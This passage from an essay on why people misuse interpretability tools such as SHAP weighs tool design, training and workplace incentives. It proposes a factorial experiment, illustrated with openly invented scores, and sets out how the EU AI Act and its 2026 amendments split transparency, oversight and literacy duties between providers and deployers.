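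A supporter of glassbox models can reply that a faithful chart at least makes a correct judgement possible. Because the spike was on the screen, a warning or a lesson about missing data could have helped that data scientist. This is a good reason to start with a faithful explanation, but if users also need warnings or lessons, choosing a glassbox model will not prevent misuse by itself. The recommendation also does little to help someone examining a large language model, because no model that people can simply read is comparably capable.

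### The case against the workplace

Parasuraman and Riley called it abuse when managers automate a job carelessly, and managers can cause a similar problem with interpretability tools. People use a tool for whatever their job requires, so if managers reward fast deployment, or want an explanation that will satisfy a customer, even a trained person with a good tool has reason to use it carelessly. The managers should then answer for the misuse.

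The interviews by Hong and colleagues provide some support for this. The builder whose plots reassured auditors gained more freedom in choosing models. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues observed something similar. Their most experienced participants already had ways of checking predictions, so some did not expect to use the tool in their own work, but they thought it would help them explain predictions to less experienced people. One, who worked with medical data, called such a tool a "must-have" because the team had to educate customers quickly. Participants in customer-facing jobs more often answered with broad groups of features, while those with more machine learning experience tended to rely on individual features. The study had ten participants, so these differences are only suggestive.

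Experiments offer stronger evidence that incentives matter. In the maze study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger, although their skills and displays were the same. But a 50-cent bonus is very different from a deadline at a bank, and none of these studies varied deadlines or pressure to deploy while keeping the tool and training the same. They support the claim that the workplace affects how people use tools, but they don't show that it matters more than design or skill.

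The same errors occur outside the workplace. The data scientists in Kaur's sessions had no manager waiting for a finished model, yet they accepted suspicious charts. Defenders of the workplace explanation can answer that people bring their work habits with them, and that flat payments in experiments give participants a reason to hurry. Neither answer explains why AI agents, which have no pay or employer, also left useful tools unused.

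### An experiment that would separate design from training

Researchers could test whether design or training matters more by varying both in the same experiment. They would randomly assign practitioners to the old or new design of a tool, with or without training, and give everyone the same realistic task, such as deciding which of several credit models are ready to use. Some models would be sound and others would have planted faults. The sound models are needed because a warning or a course might just make people suspicious of every model.

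The training would have to continue until people passed a test on reading the tool's output, because otherwise a poor result could again mean that they had not understood the tutorial. The untrained groups should spend the same time on an unrelated lesson. The new display must not simply identify the fault, and the researchers should check beforehand that the explanations contain enough information to find it. A fifth group without the tool would show whether any of the four combinations is better than no tool.

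The following invented scores show the percentage of models that each group judges correctly.

| Old design, untrained | Old design, trained | New design, untrained | New design, trained | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 70 | 71 | The design caused most of the errors |
| 50 | 70 | 52 | 71 | Lack of training caused most of the errors |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 | Each remedy helps separately |
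| 50 | 51 | 52 | 70 | People need both remedies |
| 50 | 70 | 70 | 71 | Either remedy is enough |
| 50 | 51 | 51 | 52 | Neither remedy works |

To tell whether the remedies depend on each other, researchers would calculate

interaction = (gain from training with the new design) − (gain from training with the old design)

This is zero in the third row. In the fourth it is (70 − 52) − (51 − 50) = 17 points, so training works only with the new design. In the fifth it is (71 − 70) − (70 − 50) = −19 points, because people who have one remedy gain little from the other.

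The last row would not prove that the method or the workplace is to blame, since the redesign or the course might have been poor. Researchers could test those positions by adding groups with a glassbox model or a tight deadline, but each added condition doubles the number of groups.

Even the basic version would need many participants, because with equal groups the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of design or training. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, 25 people per group would give a standard error of 10 points for the interaction, so even an interaction of 17 points could be due to chance. With 100 people per group, that standard error falls to 5 points.

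Earlier experiments have come close to this design. Lai and colleagues varied both training and highlighting, and He and colleagues varied both whether participants received a tutorial and whether they saw explanations. But neither experiment asked practitioners to do their normal work or compared an established interpretability tool with a redesigned version.

A clear result would still leave part of the dispute open. If either redesign or training were enough to prevent the errors, a designer could fix the tool once, whereas a five-hour course for 1,000 users would take 5,000 hours, and new staff would need it too. That would favour redesign, even though users' lack of training had contributed to the errors.

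### How the EU AI Act divides the duty

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both designer and user. For high-risk AI systems, which include many used in lending and recruitment, some duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and others fall on the deployer, such as a bank that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, weakening one of these duties and postponing the others.

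| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025; current wording from 27 July 2026 |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Provider | Enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
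| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign suitable people to oversee the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

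The provider's duties resemble the argument from cockpit design. Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances in which normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse of the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14 as applying human oversight to the same two situations. Researchers have repeatedly documented people using SHAP for what-if questions, so a provider that builds a SHAP chart into a credit system would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable.

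The European Commission's published text of Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a glassbox model, and Article 13 requires details of a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

A company that supplies a tool for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The 2026 regulation keeps an exemption for tools released to the public under a free and open-source licence, such as SHAP and LIME, so their designers do not have this duty. A provider that builds SHAP into its product therefore has to make the result understandable, although it did not design the method.

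Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses the argument about working conditions, because a trained reviewer who cannot overrule the system is of little use. But the article does not specify how much time a reviewer should have for each case. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that following the instructions for use may create a serious risk.

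The 2026 amendments weakened the more general training duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, especially on smaller ones. Because the amendments did not change the training requirement in Article 26, a bank will still need trained people to oversee a high-risk credit model.

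The amendments may also reduce some providers' duties. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify the regulated products for which it will limit requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14, where other EU law already gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission cannot use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Article 26.

Providers also lack detailed guidance on how transparent a system must be. A provider that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Article 13 itself does not require a provider to test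 whether users interpret the output correctly.
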